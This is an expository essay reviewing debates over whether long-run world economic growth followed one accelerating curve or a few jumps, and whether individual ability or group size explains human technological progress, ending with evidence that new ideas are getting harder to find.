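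Whether progress is accelerating "in general" therefore depends on how one combines fast technologies with slow ones. Suppose one product gets 2% cheaper every year and another gets 40% cheaper, that these rates stay constant, and that $1 buys one unit of each at the start. If we add up the units of each that $1 buys, the total grows by 34% in the first year and by 66% a year after a decade. If we instead measure the combined cost of one unit of both, it falls by 21% in the first year but by little more than 2% a year after a decade, because almost all the remaining cost is in the slow product.

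## Whether long-run growth is one accelerating curve or a few jumps

Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, weights different products by their market prices. By the usual estimates, it grew less than 0.01% a year around 10,000 BCE and grows about 3% a year now. Economists agree that the growth rate rose, but not on how. If it rose gradually, with each expansion of the economy bringing the next one sooner, a single feedback loop may have operated since farming began. If it stayed low for thousands of years and then jumped, a few rare changes in how people produce things explain most of the acceleration, leaving much less for feedback theories to explain.

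### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) described history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. Hanson used a world product series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, but replaced the figures from before 10,000 BCE with newer ones drawn partly from genetics. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

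In Hanson's account, a new kind of economy starts small inside the old one and grows at its own constant rate. Suppose it makes up 1% of the total and grows 3% a year, while everything else grows 0.1%. Total growth is then about 0.13%, and nobody notices the new economy. After about 160 years the two parts are equally large and total growth has risen to about 1.55%, even though neither part's growth rate has changed.

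A plain sum of this kind needed four exponentials to fit the data, and Hanson found one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, hard to interpret. In the May 2000 draft he preferred to combine three exponentials with a more flexible formula:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new economies. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger value makes the changeover more abrupt, and a value close to 0 spreads it over many doublings. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson thinks the two differ because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry improved each other.

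| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The first row describes the largest animal brains, not economic output. Hanson included it because human economies could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large brain.

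This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But we would expect the model to fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

Hanson then estimated how fast the economy would grow after another jump of the same kind. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the earlier speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote of a doubling time "measured in days" and called the evidence for it weak. The date of the jump is even less certain. Industry has already produced more doublings than hunting or farming did, so by that count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected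 the change within a century or so and thought it would take less than five years.

He also tested the method on data that stopped in 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, but it has since overestimated growth. If industry and the older economy contributed equally in 2020, total growth should have been halfway between their two rates, or about 5.5% a year. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year.

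### What might have started the industrial mode

If a new mode of growth has its own rate from the start, we should be able to trace its origin to something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years while the rest of the economy grew slowly. Hanson found a candidate in Price's data on scientific journals. Around 1750, the number of journals was doubling about every 15 years, while world product took about a century to double.

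Hanson suggested that the industrial mode depends on a new way of spreading knowledge. In the farming era, seeds and tools spread mainly from place to place, among people who were not specialists. In the industrial era, scientists and engineers exchange ideas with others in their field, in writing and over any distance. This explanation fits Mokyr's account of learned societies and technical publishing, and requires no change in anyone's intelligence. Hanson called the evidence weak, since it consists of a rough match between two dates and two doubling times.

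He suggested that a faster mode may not be able to appear until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people may find new modes by chance, and a larger economy makes more attempts. The second explanation brings back part of the smooth theory, because size again determines how soon growth speeds up.

### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman went back to a single curve but added chance. His model treats output y as the only variable:

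growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The constant s sets the overall pace, and δ is usually negative, because people lose skills and equipment wears out. B is the exponent written as b in the growth equations, and a value above zero makes growth faster than exponential. The shocks have lasting effects because a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which affects all later growth.

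Using 36 estimates of world product since 10,000 BCE, Roodman put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output grows 3.5-fold.

Roodman then ran the fitted model many times from the same starting point to produce alternative histories. In a sample of 20 in his plain-language account, output went to infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and had not done so by 5000 CE in others. The median year for reaching infinity was 1527. When he started from actual 2019 output instead, the median was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10^69.

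Roodman varied the data to see how much the date depended on them.

| Data | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| World product since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| Same, with older figures lowered | 2050 |
| Same, with older figures raised | 2043 |
| World product since 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

In the second and third rows, he changed the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and recent ones by about 1%. This tests what happens if all the old estimates are wrong in the same direction. It does not test errors that vary from date to date, which could create or hide an acceleration.

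The model fits less well around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and found that output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even with the model fitted to all earlier data. Since 1990, output has been consistently lower than the model predicts. Independent random shocks should not produce three high values in a row, followed later by four low ones. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

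### Why the forecast is too fast

Davidson's main criticism is that the model implies far faster growth today than anyone observes. In the model, the number of years until infinity is T = 1/(b·g), where g is the starting growth rate. With b at 0.55, reaching infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019. If the economy instead starts from the 3.7% a year it averaged after 2000, the date moves to 2068. Starting from 2%, which is closer to growth in the richest countries, moves it to 2110.

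The gap between world output and the smooth curve that leads to 2047 has widened since 2019. On that curve, the world economy would be about 69% larger in 2026 than in 2019, but it is actually somewhat over 20% larger.

The model goes wrong here because it predicts growth from the size of the economy alone. It therefore predicts fast growth for any large economy, regardless of that economy's recent growth. It doesn't separately account for the fall in birth rates, which broke the feedback loop between output and population. Davidson therefore trusts its forecasts only if something, such as AI, restores that loop.

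Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He points out that standard models predict steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If an economy can invest its output in better technology as well as in more workers and machines, growth tends to keep accelerating. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of technology and one of each other input, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit to each. Doubling both technology and the other inputs quadruples output. The economy can then add four more units of each, so every input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36.

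The same kind of model can also produce a collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output shot upwards, exhausted the resources and fell to almost nothing. He considers this scenario unrealistic in its details, partly because people would change their behaviour. He concludes more broadly that the human economy is unstable and could either speed up again, most plausibly through AI, or crash. This is a weaker claim than a forecast for 2047, and the slow growth since 1990 is weaker evidence against it.

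### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Hanson and Roodman both depend on population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane calls most of their national figures for before 1500 "little more than guesses". *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), from What We Owe the Future, compared six datasets and found that all used broadly the same method, educated guesswork.

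Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. Their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. In one set of error margins, he uses 75% either way for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

Errors of that size can reverse the conclusion. In Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth sped up. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of his 170 million, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,030 years, so growth slowed down.

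The figures for before farming are worse. Hanson's hunting mode starts from about 10,000 people two million years ago. Getting from there to 4 million in 10,000 BCE takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years on average, so Hanson's doubling time depends almost entirely on the two endpoints. Roodman objects that the genetic evidence for the first figure covers only our ancestors, not everyone alive at the time.

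Roodman also found an apparent error in Kenneth Weiss's estimate, the only one between the two ends. Weiss had multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre and reported half a million people. The correct product is about 9.7 million, which is more than the estimate for 10,000 BCE. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

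Output estimates are based largely on these population figures, plus further guesses about income. Where the economic historian Angus Maddison had published no estimates, Roodman assumed a subsistence income for the earliest periods and, for later ones, assumed that income rose and fell with population.

DeLong (1998) also adjusted the modern end of the series that Hanson used. DeLong estimated that three-quarters of today's spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, and so "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income since then by a further factor of four. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which makes the industrial jump look larger. Roodman rejected the adjustment because goods had also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

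### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these data cannot support the claim that growth accelerated smoothly before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Garfinkel also analysed the usual figures as if they were accurate. For data up to 1700, his estimate of b lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for exponential growth. When he gave longer periods more weight, b was clearly positive, but mostly because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that period, there was no clear sign of acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

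Adding later data makes b positive, but this doesn't distinguish a curve from a jump. An economy that did not grow before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year would also give a positive b. A positive b only shows that growth was faster when the economy was larger, which is true under both theories.

Some archaeologists estimate past populations from the number of charcoal pieces, bones and other remains that they can date to each period. In many of the regional series Garfinkel looked at, population rose steeply around the estimated start of intensive farming, then levelled off or fell. This pattern looks more like a series of S-curves than a hyperbola. But people who change how they live also leave different remains, and Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that these data are useless for answering the question.

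He also favours a transition because growth seems to have had different causes in different eras. Farmers increased output mainly by clearing land, spreading better crops and keeping more animals, while research and fossil fuels became far more important later. China's population, for example, more than doubled in the eighteenth century, largely because potatoes and maize grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. This growth doesn't seem to show that Chinese technology was advancing quickly.

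### The replies

In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data. He agreed that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too poor to show whether growth had sped up. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence. He thought it also weakened the case for distinct modes, because slow growth in that period had been one of the best arguments against a smooth curve.

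Christiano prefers to count doublings instead of years. World product has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and slightly more than half of those doublings came after 1500. By this count, the five best-documented centuries provide about half the evidence, and growth clearly sped up during most of them. Garfinkel replied that those centuries can't show whether growth followed one curve or a few jumps, because a transition to faster growth that took a few hundred years would produce the same record.

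They also disagreed about which theory needs less explaining. Christiano argued that three separate exponentials require more assumptions than one noisy curve. He added that the many differences between farming and industrial societies make a jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel pointed to Allen's account of British wages and coal as an example, in which a chain of linked changes began with trade and ended in organised research.

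Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on b = 1, the value in Kremer's simple model, although any b above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also complained that hardly anyone in the debate had stated what kind of random error would count against their preferred curve. Without such a statement, any curve fits, because any gap between the curve and the data can be attributed to random error.

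Still, Roodman was open to the idea of jumps, since he had found the Industrial Revolution surprising in his own tests. He objected that Hanson's version makes growth depend on the date. Taken literally, it implies that the seeds of industry were already growing two million years ago. Garfinkel answered that economists have built models in which a modern sector overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level, so a jump need not depend on the date.

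In *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained*, Nielsen (2016) fitted hyperbolas to the same sparse Maddison data and made an even stronger claim, that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth. But the curve he fitted to world output reaches infinity in 1979. For population, he needs one hyperbola before about 500 BCE and a slower one after about 500 CE, so even his account contains a break.

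Better records exist for single countries. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used wages and population to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. They found no growth before 1600, modest growth for the next two centuries and a sharp acceleration around 1810. Their estimates fit a transition better than a long, steady climb, though England was a small part of the world and might have been catching up with other places.

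A history of jumps would not make future acceleration unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who had used Roodman's curve in his own forecasts, argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that Hanson's modes also suggest a dramatic speed-up this century. He admits there is no strong reason to expect jumps to follow a regular pattern. If they did, output would reach infinity in a finite time, as it does on a hyperbola. With ten doublings in each mode and a 150-fold speed-up between modes, the next mode would last about five months, the one after about a day, and all the rest together less than an hour.

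### What the shape can reveal about intelligence

A smooth curve would support the idea that one feedback has operated throughout history, but it would not show what that feedback was. Roodman's single variable, output, combines the number of people, their skills, their tools and their knowledge. Inborn ability, if it stayed the same, affects only the pace of growth. Roodman's more detailed simulation gives population, skills and equipment equal weight in production, but he chose those weights for illustration and did not estimate them from history.

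Intelligence could more easily explain part of long-run growth if growth came in jumps, because each jump could have its own cause. Only the first of Hanson's three transitions, from growing brains to human hunting economies, followed a long increase in brain size. Brains then stayed much the same through the transitions to farming and industry, each of which raised the growth rate more than a hundredfold. Growth can therefore jump without any improvement in the brain, but these later transitions don't show whether a better brain would cause a jump.

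The first transition also has the least evidence. Language as people now use it may be only 40,000 to 50,000 years old. Roodman left out data from before 10,000 BCE partly because he thought language had changed how ideas spread. Yet Hanson's series has no data points between 750,000 and 10,000 BCE, so a jump in growth caused by language, or by the brains that made language possible, would not appear in it.

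## Whether abler individuals or larger groups explain human technology

Fossils and stone tools cover the period when human brains grew, but economic data barely go back that far. For later periods, researchers have compared societies of different sizes and people of different abilities, and have run laboratory experiments that vary group size. Most of the comparisons show only correlations. The experiments are better at showing causes, but they last hours rather than generations.

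### Brains and tools in human evolution

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over three million years. Australopithecus, an early upright relative, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, little more than a chimpanzee's, and people today average about 1,350. Tools also improved, but not at the same pace. Homo erectus began making handaxes, large stone tools worked on both faces, about 1.75 million years ago. People were still making recognisable handaxes 300,000 years ago, although brains had grown by about half since then.

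Tools began to change much faster after handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. By then some people in Africa had brains of nearly modern size, as skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show. This timing fits the idea that bigger brains mattered, but most of the change came much later, when brains were no longer growing.

Some researchers think that the brain got a late "upgrade", such as better working memory. *The acheulean handaxe* argues that an upgrade about 100,000 years ago would explain the signs of modern behaviour at several African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but not why they disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later returned, since people don't lose an inherited ability and then get it back.

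Size is a crude measure of a brain, though. The Moroccan skulls are long and low, and Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the rounder modern shape developed gradually, reaching its present form between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Some of the later change in tools could reflect a change in the brain other than size.

Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, yet most archaeologists consider their technology simpler than that of the modern humans who replaced them. *On the antiquity of language* attributes the difference mainly to population size. Europe had about a tenth as many Neanderthals as modern humans soon afterwards, and their thinly spread groups repeatedly died out locally. This is an inference from two populations that also differed in other ways.

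Yudkowsky uses the growth of the brain as evidence that better thinking is useful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thought were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough uses efficient bulbs to cut the electricity bill. Brains grew instead, so he concludes that people with larger brains must have thought better and that better thinking must have helped them leave more descendants. He admits that this is weak evidence of how large either effect was.

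The argument is a good one, but it concerns how many descendants people left rather than what they invented. A child who can remember every step of removing the poison from a root benefits from a bigger brain without inventing anything. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich have argued that brains grew largely for this reason. As groups accumulated more knowledge, the ability to learn it became more useful, and better learners could preserve more of it. On this reading, the fossils show that learning from other people was an advantage, but not how much a cleverer individual could have achieved alone.

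Yudkowsky's reasoning also applies to the last 300,000 years, when technology sped up even though human brains had stopped getting larger. Difficult births may have limited the size of babies' heads, but he doubts that this limit was strict, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours. He infers that recent prehistory did not strongly select for larger brains.

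### Apes and small children

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested the learning explanation in 2007. They gave the same problems to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some problems concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and orangutans 59%. Other problems were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution after seeing it demonstrated. The children got about 74% of these right, and the apes about a third.

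So toddlers were no better than chimpanzees at working things out for themselves, but they were far better at learning from others. The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected to such comparisons because the children interacted with members of their own species and had grown up in ordinary homes, whereas the apes had to learn from humans and lived in captivity. The toddlers' reasoning was also still developing. Human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical problems, and the study can't show how much of that advantage comes from the brain and how much from years of learning.

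### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

If learning from others is the human advantage, a society's size should affect its technology. Henrich's equation predicts that a shrinking group loses its hardest skills first, and his main example was Tasmania. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that Tasmania does not fit this prediction because the skill lost there was an easy one. Bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Afterwards the Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

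People on the mainland may have invented some of the tools that the Tasmanians lacked, such as boomerangs, after the sea cut the island off. The absence of those tools would still fit Kremer's comparison of landmasses, in which small populations invent less, but it would not be an example of lost skill.

Vaesen and colleagues also question Henrich's assumption about what a group would do after losing its best makers. Suppose people who used to net 100 fish a day now net 90. In Henrich's model, they switch to something simpler, such as a hook and line. But they could also practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch because they have fewer people to feed.

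Their most important objection is that group size matters in the model because people copy the most skilled person, and the effect disappears if children copy only their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that people first learn from their parents and later from anyone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich and colleagues leave the dispute about Tasmania itself for a separate paper.

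Better evidence comes from comparing many societies. For *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd collected records of the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies at the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and their working parts. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which counted as 16. The table shows six of the ten societies.

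| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
| Yap | 4,800 | high | 43 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. But Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and only five and a half times as many kinds of tool, so the benefit of size was modest, as it is in Henrich's equation. The Trobriand Islands had fewer kinds than Yap despite having more people and plenty of contact. With only ten cases, a few unusual islands could change the correlation.

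Farming and herding societies elsewhere show a similar pattern. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found that, across 40 of them, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) discusses surveys of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. People who may starve if a hunt fails have a strong reason to make elaborate equipment.

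Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population alongside at least one rival explanation. Two of them, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population, and six did not. Even those two did not account for specialisation. Larger societies can support full-time carpenters and blacksmiths, who get more practice, so these societies may have better tools even if nobody benefits from having more people to copy.

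Henrich and colleagues answer that the unfavourable studies counted the wrong people. They argue that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, and a band of hunter-gatherers may belong to a network many times its own size. Kline and Boyd chose islands partly because it is easier to tell how much contact islanders had with other groups. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (2020), add that some studies reuse the same data, so a simple tally of results is misleading. Counting the whole network is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test wherever nobody has measured contact.

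The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, reran the models, defining complexity by how strongly the parts of a thing depend on one another instead of by how hard the thing is to copy. Population size then mattered much less.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of unmeasured contact because researchers can decide who learns from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one of the two on a computer in each of 15 rounds. The program scored each drawing by how much food the tool would catch, and group members could see one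 another's designs and scores. Most players began with tools worse than those in the video. The two largest group sizes ended with the best designs.

The net was the harder tool, and small groups often stopped making it. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. They argued that a group of 16 has many more chances than a pair to include someone who still makes nets. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player working alone would have had a 20% chance of drawing a net in the last round. The table compares the results with those expected from that chance if group members did not influence one another.

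| Group size | Groups | Groups with no nets at the end | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this measure, Andersson and Read are wrong that large groups did worse, but the large groups' advantage came simply from having more members. Derex counts this as a success for the theory, which relies on the same effect, and one remaining net-maker could indeed teach everyone else.

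Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people benefit from having more examples to learn from. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (2014), gave 80 people a jigsaw puzzle. Performance improved from one set of players to the next when each learner could see three earlier attempts, but not when each saw only one. Nicolas Fay and colleagues found the reverse with paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). The planes flew farther over successive generations when learners saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four. The extra planes seem to have overloaded their memory. Derex and Mesoudi object that the experimenters made learners spend 90 seconds on each plane in random order, so nobody could study only the best one. They count five experiments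 by four research teams that support an effect of group size.

### Reasoning and numbers together

These experiments vary the size of the group but not the ability of its members. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, varied both. Their 300 students had 45 minutes to combine six basic resources into tools, and those tools into further tools, with the goal of building and decorating a totem pole. Even a plain log took at least eight inventions. Some students worked alone and others in groups that could see one another's scores and methods. For comparison, simple computer programs played the same game by trying combinations at random.

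| Players | Average score | Share who built a totem |
|---|---|---|
| Random program, alone | 51 | 0% |
| Random programs in groups of six | 99 | 0.004% |
| Person alone | 181 | 18% |
| People in groups of three | 774 | 70% |
| Six people in three pairs, with occasional contact between pairs | 1,275 | 100% |
| People in groups of six | 1,461 | 87% |

One person outscored a group of six random programs, so a larger group did not make up for a lack of reasoning. But one person scored far lower than a group of six people. Replacing a lone program with a lone person multiplied the score by 3.5, and putting programs in groups multiplied it by 1.9. If the two effects had multiplied each other, groups of six people would have scored about 350. They scored four times that, so reasoning and being in a group each increased the benefit of the other.

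The gap doesn't seem to be explained by six people having six times as long to think as one. The best of the 60 people who played alone scored 1,250, less than the average in the groups of six. The groups relied on sharing methods, and their average fell to 654 when members could see one another's inventions but not how to make them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about differences between people. It compared human players with programs that did not reason at all, whereas the argument about human history concerns somewhat better brains. Derex and Boyd also note that everyday intuitions about axes and wood helped the players, and they expect reasoning to help less in a task such as building a kayak, where it is harder to see why a design works.

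In 2019 Derex, Boyd and two colleagues had students in France adjust weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a one-metre track. The students worked in chains of five, and each one after the first saw the last two settings the previous student had tried. The average speed rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the last, with a maximum possible of about 154. Their understanding did not improve. On ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster, the first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last 4.5.

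In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered at most one of the two factors that mattered, and students who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other.

A technology can therefore improve without anyone understanding it better, at least when it has only four adjustable parts and gives a clear score within seconds. However, even students without a theory tended to put the weights in sensible places, so they were not guessing blindly. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding rose with the wheel's speed, so it is uncertain whether the original result holds even for wheels.

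### Kasparov against the World

A group gains from its numbers only if it can combine what its members know. In Kasparov's 1999 game against the World, a few young chess stars suggested moves, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky estimates that the voters had roughly 10,000 times as many synapses, or connections between neurons, as Kasparov. He attributes the result to how badly people transfer skills, since the World's players could work together only through messages and votes.

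The game is weak evidence about groups in general, partly because Kasparov read the team's discussions and partly because it was only one game. Most of the voters were also too weak at chess to add anything, so counting their synapses exaggerates the strength of his opposition. Finally, a group's mistakes hurt it in chess in a way they usually don't in invention. The World team had to play whichever move won the vote, while a village can ignore 99 bad fishing nets and copy one good one.

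### Ability and invention in modern societies

Average scores on intelligence tests have risen for decades, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Feng, a psychology student writing for the London School of Economics, puts the gain at 9 to 15 points every 30 years since 1948, with a slowdown towards the end of the century. A gain of 15 points would raise the share of people who score above 130, by the old standard, from about 2% to 16%. If the tests measured the ability to invent, invention should have surged. But growth in American output per hour slowed from about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 to about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

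Ability may still matter despite this comparison, because new ideas may have become harder to find just as people became better at finding them. The scores may also exaggerate how much ability rose. They rose most on abstract puzzles and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic, and Flynn thought that earlier generations were simply used to thinking about concrete situations. Feng notes that gains are now largest in developing countries and have stalled in rich ones, which suggests that they follow economic development more than they cause it. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose and then fell, and that both changes also appeared between brothers, which points to changes in how people live rather than in their genes.

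School tests give more support to the explanation based on individual ability. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared economic growth in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. Where pupils scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics and science, a very large difference, income per person grew about two percentage points a year faster. Once they included test scores, years of schooling explained little of the difference in growth.

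This is a correlation, and growth could also pay for better schools. To test for causation, Hanushek and Woessmann looked at immigrants in the United States. Those who had gone to school in a country with high scores earned more, but those from the same countries who had gone to American schools did not. This is good evidence that skills learned at school raise earnings, but weaker evidence about national growth. Many of the scores came from pupils who were still at school near the end of the period studied. When Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years, they found a much weaker relationship. Fast growth in poorer countries also comes largely from adopting existing technology, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the world invents.

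In a 2019 study, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Children who were good at mathematics at about age eight were more likely to invent, but differences in mathematics scores explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Children who grew up among inventors in a particular field were more likely to invent in that field, which is hard to explain by general ability.

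Philippe Aghion and colleagues found a larger role for ability in Finland, where the army gives conscripts an intelligence test. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even compared with their brothers. Accounting for scores and parents' education greatly reduced the effect of parents' income. Comparing brothers removes many differences between families, but the results are still correlations. The study also compares people within one society, so it doesn't show whether that society would invent more if everyone's score went up.

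Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied the Industrial Revolution in France, using subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* to estimate how many people in each city were interested in science and technology. Cities with more subscribers per inhabitant grew faster after about 1750 but not before, while the general literacy rate did not predict growth. In the mid-nineteenth century, firms in modern industries were also more productive in places with more subscribers. The researchers tried to allow for earlier prosperity, but the results are correlations, and people who could afford an expensive encyclopedia may also have had money to invest in factories. The results fit Mokyr's view that a small, well-informed minority advanced the technology of the period. However, subscribing to an encyclopedia is a sign of education and curiosity, and is weak evidence of inborn ability.

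## Whether new ideas become harder to find

Test scores rose during the twentieth century and the number of researchers grew many times over, but economic growth did not speed up. One explanation is that each advance takes more work than the last. In Jones's equation this means a φ below 1, but the equation can't show whether the explanation is true.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested it by measuring research productivity, which they define as

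research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and decades later it takes 400 researchers to do the same, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters. One way to count researchers is to divide research spending by the average pay of university graduates. This count includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers if employers pay them less.

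### The cost of keeping Moore's law going

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, to a doubling every 40 days. The growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

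The factor depends on whose research is counted. It is 8 with a narrower definition of chip research and 26 with a broader one. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel was a young company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth.

Research effort grew 18-fold over the 43 years, but there were about 21 doublings in that time, a more than millionfold gain. Each doubling required only about 15% more researchers than the one before.

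Bloom and colleagues did similar calculations for other fields.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | none (a 1.7-fold rise) |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
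| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

For diseases, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. But the figure had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s, so discoveries in a field can become easier to make before they become harder.

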